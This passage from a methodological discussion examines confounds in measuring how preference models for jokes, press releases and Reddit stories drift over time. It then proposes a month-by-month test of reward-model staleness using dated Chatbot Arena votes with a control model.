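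Part of the full model's drift comes from having less training data. For press releases, it trained on 1,550 items dated up to the cutoff, while the all-years model trained on 1,969. On two other tasks, AUC rose by about 0.03 each time the training data doubled. At that rate, the missing items would account for about 0.01 of the 0.066 drift, though Spangher and colleagues say the effect could be a few hundredths with so little data. Training the all-years model on a random 1,550 items would remove this doubt.

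Another problem is that the dates are those of the items, not the judgments. A joke from December 2018 counts as early data even if many of its votes arrived in 2019. The early model may therefore have learned from a few judgments made after its cutoff, which would make drift look smaller than it was.

Votes also depend on who sees an item. For stories on Reddit, posting time and position in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, compared with 0.792 for the full model using the text of the stories. If a site changes how it orders posts, a model trained on old votes can lose accuracy even if readers' tastes stay the same. Press coverage depends heavily on which company issued the release, so a change in the mix of companies could have a similar effect.

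Each task also had only one cutoff year, and a 2015 cutoff for jokes might have given a different result. Spangher and colleagues separately analyzed results by the age of the items, but they used models trained on all years, so that analysis cannot measure how quickly a model goes out of date.

### Using dated chat votes

Votes on chatbot answers would be closer to the data that developers use for alignment. Chen analysed dated Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, which could support a test like the one in CreativePreferences. An evaluator could reserve the first six months for training and test on each of the remaining ten. For each test month, she could train a reward model on all earlier votes and score it alongside the previous month's model, which would serve as a persistence baseline.

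She would also need a control trained on an equal number of votes from all 16 months, excluding the test votes. New chatbots joined the site throughout this period, so the answers changed along with the voters. If the control's accuracy also dropped, that would suggest the comparisons had become harder; if it didn't, that would suggest the tested model was outdated. To avoid pretraining leakage, the base model's training text should end before the first origin, in October 2023.
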